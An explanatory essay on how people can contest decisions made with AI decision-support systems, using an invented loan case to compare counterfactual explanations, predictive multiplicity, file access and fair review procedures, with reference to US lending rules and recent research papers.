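# Contesting AI-supported decisions, and whether graded recommendations give people more agency

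## Who decides, who is affected and what each of them sees

A decision support system is software that gives a score, a category or a recommendation to a person who then decides. Banks use them for loan applications, hospitals for treatment choices, courts for bail and universities for admissions. The decision-maker is the official or professional who reads the advice and formally decides. The affected person, also called the decision subject in much of the literature, is the person the decision is about.

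There are two disputes about these systems. One is about what an affected person needs in order to challenge a decision and get it changed, given that she often receives little more than the result. The other is about the advice the system gives decision-makers. Some designers want to replace yes-or-no recommendations with several levels or a percentage, or to let decision-makers do more than accept or reject, because they think this gives people more real influence. People on all sides talk about "agency" but often mean different people's agency, so the two disputes are easy to confuse.

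### One loan application from start to finish

In an invented case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank has data on her income, debts, missed payments and how long she has lived at her address. A model that the bank trained on earlier borrowers uses these data to estimate that she has a 0.57 probability of repaying. The bank approves applicants whose estimate is above a threshold of 0.60, so she falls short by 0.03.

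*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes lending in the same steps and uses them to formally define an incorrect decision. The steps can fail separately. The bank may have the wrong income on file, or the model may make a poor estimate from correct data.

The threshold is a policy about which mistakes to accept. If the estimate is accurate, 57 of every 100 applicants like her would repay, so the bank is turning down someone who would probably have repaid. This can be rational, because a bank that only wanted to maximise expected profit would set the threshold at 0.60 if a default cost it one and a half times what a repaid loan earned. An applicant who thinks 0.60 is too cautious disagrees with the bank's policy, whereas an applicant with the wrong income on file is disputing a fact. Freiesleben and colleagues address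 errors of fact and estimation but don't challenge the policy.

Next, the software shows its output to a loan officer, who decides whether to follow the advice or override it. Then the bank writes to the applicant. In the United States, these letters are governed by *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a rule published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator. The bank has 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant, and if it denies the loan, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A letter saying only that she missed the qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the words "length of residence" are enough, and more than four reasons are unlikely to help her. She may therefore learn that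 her income and her address counted against her without seeing either 0.57 or 0.60, although a separate statute can require the bank to disclose a credit score it used.

Under the Council of the EU's text of the new consumer credit directive, a bank that rejects an applicant after automated processing must, where applicable, tell her about her right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision. Spain had not approved a reform of its national law by the 20 November deadline, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). If the applicant uses such a procedure, her challenge is the last step in the sequence.

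### The same output shown three ways

The bank can choose whether the software shows the officer the word "reject", the word "borderline" or the figure "57%". "Borderline" belongs to a scale with four levels: weak (below 0.50), borderline (0.50 to 0.65), good (0.65 to 0.80) and strong (above 0.80). Advice with two possible values is a binary recommendation, while advice given as a number or in three or more ordered levels is a graded display.

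These messages differ in more than their level of detail. The officer learns from "reject" that the applicant is below the threshold, but not how far below; an estimate of 0.12 would produce the same word. If he sees "borderline", he knows that she is close to the threshold but not which side she is on, since an applicant at 0.62, whom the bank's rule would approve, gets the same label. A four-level scale contains the yes-or-no answer only if one of its boundaries is exactly at the threshold, and here none is. The officer can work out both the side and the distance from the number if he knows that the threshold is 0.60, but if he doesn't, he may read 57% as a pass.

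All three displays leave out the margin of error of the estimate itself. A probability of 0.57 reflects uncertainty about whether she will repay, but the officer cannot tell from it whether another reasonable model, trained on the same records, would have put her at 0.52 or 0.63.

### How many answers the officer may give

How finely the software grades its advice and how many responses the officer can choose from are separate design choices, so a system can have graded advice without graded responses, or the reverse. If a loan officer's screen shows "57%" above two buttons, approve and decline, the advice is graded but the response is not. If the screen shows only "reject", but the officer may approve a smaller loan, ask for recent payslips or pass the file to a colleague, the response is graded but the advice is not.

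Under the CFPB rule, American lenders can do more than approve or deny an application. They can also make a counteroffer or, if information is missing, send a written request that specifies it. The commentary also describes a practice similar to a "borderline" grade. When an application falls into what the CFPB calls a "gray band", some lenders neither approve nor deny it on the score, and a person assesses it instead. If the application is then denied, the reasons in the letter must come from both the scoring and the personal assessment. The gray band changes how the application is handled, which a "borderline" label above the same two buttons need not do.

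Experiments mix these choices too, so it helps to check what a given study varied. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments in which people decide with AI advice. In several, participants predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, yes or no. In others, they rated the likelihood of a new crime or a missed court date from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The grades in this second group are in the participant's answer, and Lai and colleagues suspect that the finer question makes the model's output harder to assess and use.

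Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, varied the number of permitted responses. Their 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Everyone saw six possible actions but, depending on their group, could select one, two, four or all six. The software greyed out the rest. The results are relevant to the buttons the officer is given, but are little help in deciding whether he should see a word or a percentage.

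### Two people with different interests

The officer usually sees the display, while any right to contest the decision belongs to the applicant. Research on displays has mostly studied the officer. Lai and colleagues, for instance, included a study in their survey only if it focused on human decision-makers. The defendant or borrower mostly appears in such experiments as a profile for participants to judge.

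A decision maker's interests may not match those of the person affected. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), a study of professionals in fields including journalism, law and medicine, describes how their goals can diverge from those of their organisations, clients and patients. Similarly, in lending, the bank sets the threshold, the loan officer works under it, and the applicant lives with the result.

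So if the bank replaces "reject" with "57%", the officer may gain discretion while the applicant gets the same letter as before. Whether she is better off depends on how he uses that discretion, since he can decline someone at 62% as well as approve her at 57%. An appeals panel that can reverse the officer shifts influence from him to her, because she gains a way to change the outcome and his decision is no longer final.

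The officer's presence also makes the applicant's challenge harder in one respect. She would need to know both what the model produced and how the officer used it, since he can misuse a good estimate or make up for a bad one. For this reason, Huang and Grote (2026) restrict their account in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* to fully automated decisions. This leaves a serious gap, because most of the decisions at issue in lending offices, hospitals and courts are not fully automated.

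### Output, explanation, recourse and contestation

After a rejection, the applicant may be able to do much more than look at the result, or hardly more than that.

| | What it is | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing an output | Learning the result or the advice, without grounds | "Declined", or "57%" |
| Receiving an explanation | Learning what produced the output | "With an income $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan" |
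| Recourse | Advice on what to change about oneself to get a better decision next time, taking the first decision as correct | Earn $5,000 more, then reapply |
| Contestation | Challenging the past decision as wrong or unjustified, with a view to having it changed | "My income is $5,000 higher than your file shows. Decide again." |

The explanation in the table is a counterfactual, a statement of how the output would have differed had some input been different. The $5,000 example comes from Huang and Grote. If the bank's data are right, the applicant can respond by saving or looking for a job, but if the data are wrong by that amount, she can use the explanation as evidence to contest the decision. She can't tell which applies from the explanation alone, so she needs to see what the bank has on file.

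Huang and Grote distinguish recourse from contestation by time and attitude. Recourse is cooperative and aims at a future decision. The applicant accepts the bank's judgement and wants to know how to satisfy it. Contestation is adversarial and concerns a past decision. The applicant suspects that the bank made a mistake, and the bank may have reasons, such as liability, for not wanting her to find it. A bank can therefore give generous recourse advice without making its decisions contestable, and the advice may even encourage her to spend a year fixing something that was never wrong.

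Contestability is the degree to which a decision and its surroundings make a successful challenge possible. People other than the applicant can also bring challenges, and they can challenge more than a single decision. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024), a study of American public defenders, sorts challenges by who brings them, when they bring them, and whether they target a single output, a decision or a whole system. The applicant's case is a narrow one, in which an affected person, perhaps with an advocate, disputes one decision after it has been made.

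### Meaningful agency and felt control

"Agency" has no settled meaning in research on human-computer interaction. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers in the field from 1990 to 2022. Some used the word to mean the experience of causing an outcome, others used it to mean material influence on a situation, and few gave a specific definition.

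In both disputes, meaningful agency is the ability to change the outcome for reasons of one's own. Felt control is the impression of having that ability. The reasons matter because an officer who approved every tenth rejected file at random would change plenty of outcomes without exercising any judgement. A fair test is to give someone a good reason and see whether the outcome changes. If the officer sees a signed contract for a better-paid job, which was not in the model's data, can he get the loan approved because of it? If the applicant proves that the income on file is wrong, does the bank reverse its decision?

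Officers can feel more or less in control of a decision than they are. An officer who ponders "57%" for ten minutes and then declines everyone below 60% may feel fully in charge, yet every applicant would get the same letter if the software had decided alone. Faas and colleagues recount the opposite case, from a study by Strich and colleagues. Loan officers whose main job was to enter data and pass on the system's decision began altering the inputs to influence the result, which gave them a way to affect decisions they had no formal authority to make. This served applicants poorly, because they could hardly contest an influence that nobody had told them about.

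The difference between feeling agency and affecting the outcome matters when reading experiments, because it is easier to give people a questionnaire than to count changed outcomes. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of creative tools, measures felt agency explicitly because it does not reliably track what a person contributed. That is sensible for studying artists' experience, but a study of loan decisions should measure the person's contribution.

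Agency does not guarantee better decisions either. In the drone experiment, Faas and colleagues found that participants who could select only one action felt less autonomous than those with two or more, and found the work less meaningful. They also decided more accurately, but only because the experimenters had supplied an AI that never erred, so the one remaining action was always correct.

### The positions in dispute

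Accounts of contestability differ on whether to put information or procedure first. Huang and Grote define contestability as the provision of information that an affected person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision, and Freiesleben and colleagues ask which kinds of evidence should lead a bank to reverse a decision by its own standards. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), by contrast, proposes a practical test of whether the person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) partly supports both views, arguing that nobody can contest an input or a rule that went unrecorded, but that a record creates neither a right to contest nor a procedure for doing so.

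Supporters of graded recommendations argue that an officer who sees "57%" can tell a near miss from a hopeless application and spend his attention accordingly. Defenders of a single clear recommendation reply that grades leave people unsure what is being recommended. A clinician in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), imagining a screen that read "medium risk", asked, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Experimental evidence gives this view some support. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians chose the best treatment more often when the screen showed a recommended treatment than when it listed options to avoid.

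The remaining position is that the officer's working conditions matter more than the display. These include how much time he has, what his employer does with the score, and what happens to him if he disagrees with it. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about the legal consequences of departing from advice that stays in a patient's record. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) studied a college admissions office that treated its score as a coarse signal and never as a threshold. It found little evidence that decisions there depended on which of two equally defensible scores a reviewer saw.

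## The view that contesting depends on information about the decision

On this view, the rejected loan applicant's main problem is that the bank knows things about the decision that she doesn't. She has only a letter that mentions "income" and "length of residence". If she knew which facts the bank had relied on, and what would have changed the result, she could work out whether something had gone wrong. Most people who hold this view accept that someone must also be obliged to listen to her, but they expect a hearing to be of little use to a person who has nothing to present.

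People who hold this view disagree about what someone needs to know to contest a decision. For several years, the usual answer was an explanation of the model's output. Two papers from 2026 argue that the standard explanations rarely contain enough information.

### The case for explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that companies explain individual decisions with counterfactuals. In their example, a rejected loan applicant earning £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. They hoped this would help her understand the decision, give her grounds to contest it and show her what to change before applying again.

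Wachter and colleagues treat contesting mostly as a matter of finding errors in a file. European data protection law lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but Wachter and colleagues point out that a company may hold tens of thousands of records and need not specify which ones mattered to a decision. A counterfactual about income narrows the search to one entry. If the bank has recorded £30,000 and the applicant earns £46,000, she has grounds to contest the decision without knowing why the model uses income. The bank reveals little about its model and nothing about other customers. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted companies to provide counterfactuals on request for every decision, favourable or not, including those in which a person took part.

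A decision can also be wrong because it follows a bad rule. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, noted that Wachter and colleagues' one example of successful contesting involves inaccurate or missing data. They argued that people can recognise a bad rule by comparing the explanation with what they already know. They describe a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted complications from pneumonia and associated asthma with a lower risk of death. The explanation revealed this link, but people needed to know a little about asthma to see that it was wrong and object to it. The asthma patients in the records had done better because they monitored their breathing, came to hospital early and got faster, more focused treatment.

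Selbst and Barocas doubted that this works in general. If the model had linked pneumonia deaths to skin cancer, even a specialist might not have known what to make of it. People value machine learning partly because it finds patterns that nobody expected, and intuition is a poor way to judge those patterns. For such cases, Selbst and Barocas wanted companies to document how they built the model, including the options they considered and dropped.

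Vredenburgh (2022) makes the moral argument for this view in *The Right to Explanation*. It is based on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers, plan around their rules and hold them to account for mistakes. She argues that an institution that people cannot avoid and that has power over their prospects is fair or legitimate only if they can do these things.

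Her main example is Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on the personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks that most applicants with the same score whose fathers weren't lawyers would have done nothing, because a piece of evidence alone means little to someone who doesn't know why the employer considers it relevant. She concludes that employers and other powerful institutions have a duty to tell people which rule they applied and why.

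Unlike Wachter and colleagues, Vredenburgh wants a high-level description of the rules, and an Australian case supports her. A government algorithm estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, which produced mistaken debt notices for people with seasonal or irregular work. After campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without an explanation of their own notice. But the method was simple enough to describe in one sentence. Vredenburgh accepts that for some complex systems, any rule simple enough to state will be somewhat inaccurate, and a bank's credit model could easily be one of them.

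### What it means for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it is hard to judge whether information helps someone contest a decision without first defining what makes a decision incorrect. They distinguish three decisions about the same person.

Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Her true features (income, debts and so on) are x, and the features the bank has on file are x̃. The true probability that someone with features x repays is p(x), the model's estimate is p̂, and the threshold is τ. A decision of 1 is an approval.

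- The normatively correct decision is d\* = y. The bank approves her if she would in fact repay.
- The epistemically correct decision is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The bank approves her if people with her true features repay often enough.
- The actual decision is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. The bank approves her if the model's estimate, made from the data on file, is above the threshold.

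A decision can be correct in one of these senses and incorrect in the other. If her data and the estimate of 0.57 are both accurate, the bank is epistemically correct to reject 100 applicants like her, but normatively incorrect to reject the 57 who would have repaid. If 63 would actually have repaid, the bank would have misjudged all 100 by its own standard, including the 37 who would have defaulted.

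Both standards are the bank's own. "Normative" here means only that the decision matches what the bank says it is trying to do, not that the decision is just. Freiesleben and colleagues chose these standards because most disputes never reach a court, and they expect a bank that takes its own principles seriously to concede when an applicant shows that it has broken them. They acknowledge that an applicant who objects that the model is accurate but discriminatory needs a different argument.

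They then add two weaker claims, which concern other people with features close to hers. Together these make four levels of contestability.

| Level, strongest first | What the applicant can show | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would have repaid | d̂(x̃) ≠ d\* | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features warranted approval | d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x) | Incorrect feature values, predictive multiplicity |
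| Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for some point near her | d̂(x′) ≠ d(x′) for some x′ near x̃ | Counterfactuals, Anchors |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimate is off for some point near her | p̂(x′) ≠ p(x′) for some x′ near x̃ | LIME |

If the data on file are accurate, an epistemically incorrect decision implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. Neither implication holds in reverse. Almost every model is inaccurate somewhere, so the applicant gains very little by proving that the bank's model is.

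### Why standard explanations stop short

Freiesleben and colleagues test three explanation methods, counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, each paired with the kind of intuition that Selbst and Barocas had in mind. The counterfactuals they use are very close to the person's own features. LIME makes many small changes to a person's features, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear formula to them. The formula's weights show which way each feature pushes the estimate. An Anchor is a short list of conditions that almost always produces the same decision for similar people, whatever their other features.

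Their example of a counterfactual comes from a dataset of 1,000 German credit records. They trained a decision tree on it and found a rejected applicant who had asked for 1,344 but whom the tree would have approved for 1,382. This conflicts with the sensible intuitions that near-identical applications should get the same answer and that asking for more money shouldn't help.

If near-identical applications deserve the same answer, the tree made exactly one error, either in rejecting the loan of 1,344 or in approving the one of 1,382. The counterfactual doesn't show which decision was wrong, so the applicant's case is weaker than it looks.

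An invented example shows how this can go against the person complaining. A model uses one feature, x, between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repaying equals x. The approval threshold is a probability of 0.5, so the correct rule is to reject everyone with x below 0.5. But the model estimates the probability as 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so it approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. A woman at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is rejected. Her counterfactual is at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52 and the model would approve. She is right that the two cases are alike and deserve the same decision, but the correct decision for both is rejection. Making the correct decision in both cases would take the loan away from the person at 0.26, and she would still be rejected.

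LIME does no better in this model. Around x = 0.60, the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises. LIME would perfectly reveal that the estimate moves in the wrong direction, even though the model correctly approves everyone within 0.1 of that point.

The argument about Anchors is less convincing. Here the intuition is that certain features are enough to justify approval, and the Anchor shows that the model treated other features as enough for rejection. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude only that some nearby decision is wrong. But if the intuition is correct and the applicant has those features, the bank was wrong to reject her. Their counterexample avoids this only because its rule covers values below 0.5 and the person is at 0.55, so the rule doesn't apply to that person. Their practical conclusion can still hold, because such rules are seldom reliable.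 For example, a very high salary may seem enough to justify approval, but it may not be if the applicant also has large debts. The applicant would have to prove that the rule holds, which an Anchor doesn't help her do.

The German example is limited too, because it shows what a strange counterfactual looks like but not how often a competent lender's model would produce one. Freiesleben and colleagues let the tree grow without limit to represent an overfitted model, and its accuracy was 68%. Since 70% of the loans in the dataset were good, approving every applicant would have been slightly more accurate.

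### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Predictive multiplicity occurs when models that are equally accurate overall give different predictions for the same person. It can arise because building a model involves choices that the data don't determine, some as arbitrary as the random seed used to start training.

Suppose the bank trains 20 equally good models by the same procedure on the same data. Eight approve her and 12 reject her. Whatever the correct decision for her features is, some of these models have got it wrong. If she should have been approved, 12 are wrong, and if not, eight are. So the share of models that err in her case is at least

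min(8/20, 12/20) = 0.4.

The theorem behind this estimate is P(d(x) ≠ d̂(x)) ≥ min{P(d̂(x) = 1), P(d̂(x) = 0)}, where the probability is taken over all the models that the bank's procedure might have produced. The theorem assumes that her data contain no errors, that the bank's model is a random draw from the same procedure, and that the bank has no good reason to think its model better than the others. The estimate also requires the 20 models to be drawn independently and without regard to her features. Small samples tend to give too low a figure, and the figure also varies by chance. With 20 models, a share of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.11.

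The 0.4 is a lower bound on the chance that a model drawn at random errs in her case. The theorem doesn't establish a 40% chance that this rejection was wrong, though the figure is easily misread that way. Suppose 19 of the 20 models approve an applicant and the bank happened to use the one that rejects him. The formula gives min(19/20, 1/20) = 0.05, although he has much stronger grounds for complaint than she does. Applicants would do better to ask how the models split and which side the bank's model was on than to ask for the estimate alone.

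Freiesleben and colleagues treat multiplicity as evidence that can justify reversing a decision. A split of eight to 12 is a good reason to review the file, because it shows that the bank's answer depended partly on chance, but it doesn't seem to be enough for reversal. Most of the models still reject her, and the bound can never exceed one half. To justify an approval, she would need a further principle about who gets the benefit of the doubt.

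Incorrect feature values are a simpler case. Suppose the bank's file understates her income by $5,000, and correcting it raises her estimate from 0.57 to 0.62. If the model gives the correct decision for her true features, the rejection was an error by the bank's own standard. The theorem depends on this assumption, but a bank that denied it would be rejecting the model it uses to make loans.

To argue that a decision was based on an error, a person has to see her file, since it may contain an error she would never guess, such as a court judgment against someone else with the same name. She also needs to know whether the error affected the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose what-if access, which lets a person change a limited set of inputs and see the model's resulting estimates.

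The two arguments are in some tension. She appeals to multiplicity to claim that the bank has no good reason to trust its model over the alternatives, yet she insists that the bank follow that model once her income is corrected. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, but in an informal negotiation the bank may well point out the tension.

Overruling evidence consists of facts that the model doesn't use but that would change the decision if someone took them into account. The applicant's new job contract would be one. A student accused of cheating might produce handwritten notes or the version history of an essay. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the principle of total evidence, which is that beliefs should rest on all the evidence available. They prove that if predictions are as good as possible both with and without the extra evidence, using that evidence never increases the expected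 number of normatively incorrect decisions.

This holds for the number of mistakes in general only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose a bank with a threshold of 0.60 has 100 applicants, each with a 0.65 chance of repaying. It approves them all and expects 35 defaults. New evidence then splits them into 50 people at 0.75 and 50 at 0.55. The bank approves the stronger half, of whom 12.5 will default on average, and rejects the weaker half, of whom 27.5 would have repaid on average. The expected number of mistakes rises from 35 to 40. The bank is still better off, because a threshold of 0.60 implies that it considers a default 1.5 times as bad as a missed good loan. Measured in missed good loans, its expected losses fall from 52.5 to 46.25. So extra evidence never makes the bank worse off by its own weighting of mistakes, if the evidence costs nothing to collect and the bank interprets it correctly.

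The bank has no model that includes job contracts, so nobody can calculate whether the applicant's contract raises her chance of repaying to 0.59 or to 0.70. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that she must then explain why her evidence matters, and that the result will often be a negotiation. If the bank still refuses, nobody will find out who was right, because she will have no loan to repay.

### What counterfactuals miss, and letting people ask their own questions

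The two papers differ partly because Huang and Grote require less of the evidence. Their definition of contestability requires only a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, which can mean having it reviewed or rerun. They distinguish a triggering standard, met by evidence that shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review, from an overturn standard, met by evidence strong enough to reverse the decision, and they adopt the triggering standard. An eight-to-12 split would probably meet it, and the German applicant's odd counterfactual might too.

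Even by this lower standard, Huang and Grote are pessimistic about counterfactuals as companies now generate them. Many counterfactuals are true of any rejection, and the usual software searches for the one that requires the smallest change or is easiest to act on. Those counterfactuals suit recourse, but the ones useful for contesting a decision often involve features that people can't change and that should never have mattered. In their example, Kenji is told that he would have got a job with one more year of experience. He isn't told that he would have got it if he were white, though that may also be true.

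Giving people every relevant counterfactual soon becomes impractical. A woman who was refused an interview might still have been refused if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but not if she had been a white man. Ruling out discrimination therefore means checking combinations of changes as well as single ones. There are three possibilities to check with two yes-or-no features, and 1,023 with ten.

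Other mistakes are hard to see in a counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. This is reasonable for most people, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. The model may be 95% accurate and still be wrong about him. He can use the counterfactual to argue this only if he knows about iron, anaemia and his own condition.

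In another of their examples, Aisha loses a mortgage because the bank has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. A counterfactual about the ratio would reveal the mistake, because she could calculate the true figure herself, but the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote recommend a much simpler step: the bank should check its records with her. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly propose that applicants see their files, and this is probably the least controversial idea in either paper.

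For the remaining cases, they propose letting people put a limited number of their own counterfactuals to the model. Behm could have tested whether a better personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether a different race would have. Since he would choose the questions, the employer couldn't show him only harmless counterfactuals. The number is limited because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

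A limit on queries also means people can waste them. Huang and Grote compare the affected person to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own life better than anyone but not which part of it is causing the pain. They suggest that a case worker with legal and statistical knowledge could act as the physician and help the person choose what to ask. Neither they nor Freiesleben and colleagues tested their proposals on real applicants, so it isn't known how many queries people would need, or how many people would find an error if there was one.

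### Who has to prove what

Huang and Grote require developers to show that the model is reliable overall, but leave the affected person to find the error in her own case. This is reasonable if the error is about her income, because she has her payslips. It makes little sense for predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give different predictions for the same person, because the bank has the training data and she cannot build even one other model to compare.

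Vredenburgh describes how American discrimination law divides the burden of proof. A complainant points to a troubling statistical pattern, and the employer then has to justify its practice. As a rule of thumb, the federal employment regulator looks for a hiring rate in a protected group that is 80% or less of the rate in the most successful group. Lending could work similarly, with the bank having to show that its decision was right once the applicant had met Huang and Grote's triggering standard.

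Who bears the burden of proof matters most in close cases. If eight models recommended approving an applicant and 12 recommended rejecting her, both she and the bank would struggle to prove whether the rejection was right. Whichever side bears the burden will probably lose, so the procedural rule that assigns it may decide her case.

### What a layperson can use

An applicant can recognise a wrong income immediately. She can also understand a counterfactual, but she may need the same knowledge as Yaojun to see why it matters. She could write in a letter that the bank's 20 models split eight to 12, without being able to judge whether the bank had chosen those models fairly.

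Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'* that explanations added to a complex model have very little value for lawmakers who want transparency. They prefer interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, even though some will be less accurate. An interpretable model would make it easier to give people the rules that Vredenburgh wants them to have, but it would not correct Aisha's file.

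Vredenburgh, like Huang and Grote, ends up recommending human help. She quotes a state senator from Indiana on the effects of automating welfare eligibility decisions there. People who received a notice of "failure to cooperate" used to phone their caseworker to ask which form or signature was missing. "Now they don't have anyone to call," the senator said. Vredenburgh would provide free experts and advocates, with AI systems doing some of this work where less is at stake. An expert who sees many complaints can also notice patterns that no single applicant could, such as an employer turning away everyone with Behm's diagnosis. This conclusion is sensible, but it changes the position considerably, because explanations that were supposed to be cheap now require paying people to help.

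### Why a bank would hand over the evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues' argument works best if the bank wants to be corrected. A bank loses money when it turns away someone who would have repaid, so the bank and the applicant both gain from correcting the mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave open who would provide the evidence or mediate in those cases.

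Huang and Grote's adversarial picture seems more realistic. The profit on one loan is small compared with what the bank would lose by admitting that its model makes mistakes, especially if thousands of other applicants could make the same complaint. The bank would also have to train extra models to the same standard, risk exposing trade secrets and pay people to read what applicants send in.

Multiplicity has its own problem, because the bank decides which models count as equally good. If it narrowed the range of choices or raised the required accuracy a little, more of the 20 models might agree and her split could disappear. Freiesleben and colleagues want the models drawn at random from all plausible, high-performing ones. An applicant can't check that the bank did this, but an outside auditor might be able to. Wachter and colleagues also had auditors in mind when they proposed an automated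 interface for requesting counterfactuals.

*No Right to an Explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that people have no general claim to such information, and that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Vredenburgh replies to the complaint about cost that her version of the right requires only general rules, reasons and expert help, and that employment and administrative law already impose similar duties. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that if an organisation can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them. That is a fair challenge, but a loan officer working without a model couldn't produce 20 equally good versions of his own decision process either, so critics can reasonably ask why software should meet a standard that he never had to.

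### When a person has the final say

Much of this evidence is weaker when an officer makes the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues define the actual decision as whatever follows from comparing the estimate with the threshold. If an officer reads the estimate and then makes up his own mind, no such formula describes what the bank did.

When an officer makes the decision, what-if access shows only how the advice would have changed. Suppose again that the correct income raises the applicant's estimate to 0.62. An automated system would have approved her. But the bank can reply that the officer would have declined her anyway because she had moved house recently, and she can't rerun his decision with the corrected figure to check.

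Multiplicity has a similar weakness, because it matters only to the extent that the officer follows the score. The college admissions office described earlier used its score only as a coarse signal. Overruling evidence is less affected, since an officer can consider a job contract even if the model has no input for one. But the applicant would then be appealing to the officer's judgement, and could not show that the bank had broken a definite rule of its own.

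A human review can also make the earlier explanation irrelevant. Wachter and colleagues consider a procedure in which a person decides the contested case again and disregards the algorithm. They write that an explanation of the original output might still interest the applicant but would have no practical effect on the new decision.

Vredenburgh's account depends least on automation, because she wrote it for any institution that governs people by rules, including the wholly human bureaucracy in Kafka's *The Trial*. She argues that people don't usually need to know an official's motives, because knowing the rules and the reasons for them is often enough to spot a mistake. Knowing the rules and reasons would help the applicant against an officer who had broken the bank's lending rules. It would help her much less against one who had used broad discretion badly, because the rules would have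 allowed either decision. She would then need to know what he relied on, and unless the bank made him write it down at the time, she would have only his later account.

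## The view that contesting depends on a fair review procedure

Suppose the rejected loan applicant has seen her file, and her payslips prove that the bank understated her income by $5,000. She writes to the bank and gets no answer. When she phones, the employee is sympathetic but can't reopen a rejected application. Her evidence may be good enough to reverse the decision, but nobody at the bank has to look at it.

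People who put procedure first see the lack of a fair review as the main obstacle to contesting a decision. They agree that the person affected needs information, but they think it is of little use unless someone is obliged to hear the challenge and has the power to change the result. This obligation can also produce information, because a bank that expects to defend its decisions has a reason to record why it made them.

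### A duty to listen and the power to change the result

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 real disputes over AI systems, using court documents, official statements and news reports. They rely on Bovens's model of accountability, in which an organisation has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A bank that sends a rejected applicant a list of reasons has explained its decision, but no forum has judged the bank's conduct.

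One of their cases, from Idaho, supports the procedural view well. The state used a formula to set budgets for people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. When people whose budgets had been cut tried to examine the formula, the state claimed it was a trade secret. They then argued that Idaho had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order requiring the state to replace the formula. The right to a fair hearing allowed them to challenge the cuts even though the state had withheld the information. The case doesn't show that people can do without that information, though, since it is hard to see how anyone could have a meaningful opportunity to contest a formula she isn't allowed to see.

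A hearing can also have no effect on the decision, as when a sympathetic employee on the phone can only listen. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews 19 papers on how to make AI systems open to challenge, several of which require more than a chance to complain. The reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, the two sides must exchange arguments about the particular case, and the affected person should be able to get a new decision, a reversal or compensation.

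### From professionals to affected people

Early design work on contestability focused on professionals. Hirsch and colleagues (2017), who worked on software for mental health care, described contestability as "humans challenging machine predictions". Alfrink and colleagues explain that the aim was to let the people responsible for a decision step in before a faulty prediction took effect. In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan also present contestability as a way for professionals to use algorithmic tools responsibly. They start from the fear that the tools will end up controlling their users.

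Later papers extended the idea to people affected by the decisions. Procedure matters more to them because they can't override a decision themselves and have to get someone else to act.

### A challenge in six stages

In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) divides an ideal challenge into six stages: discovery, explanation, consideration, argument, the system's reply and resolution. He acknowledges that real disputes are much messier, but the stages still help identify where an ordinary person is likely to give up.

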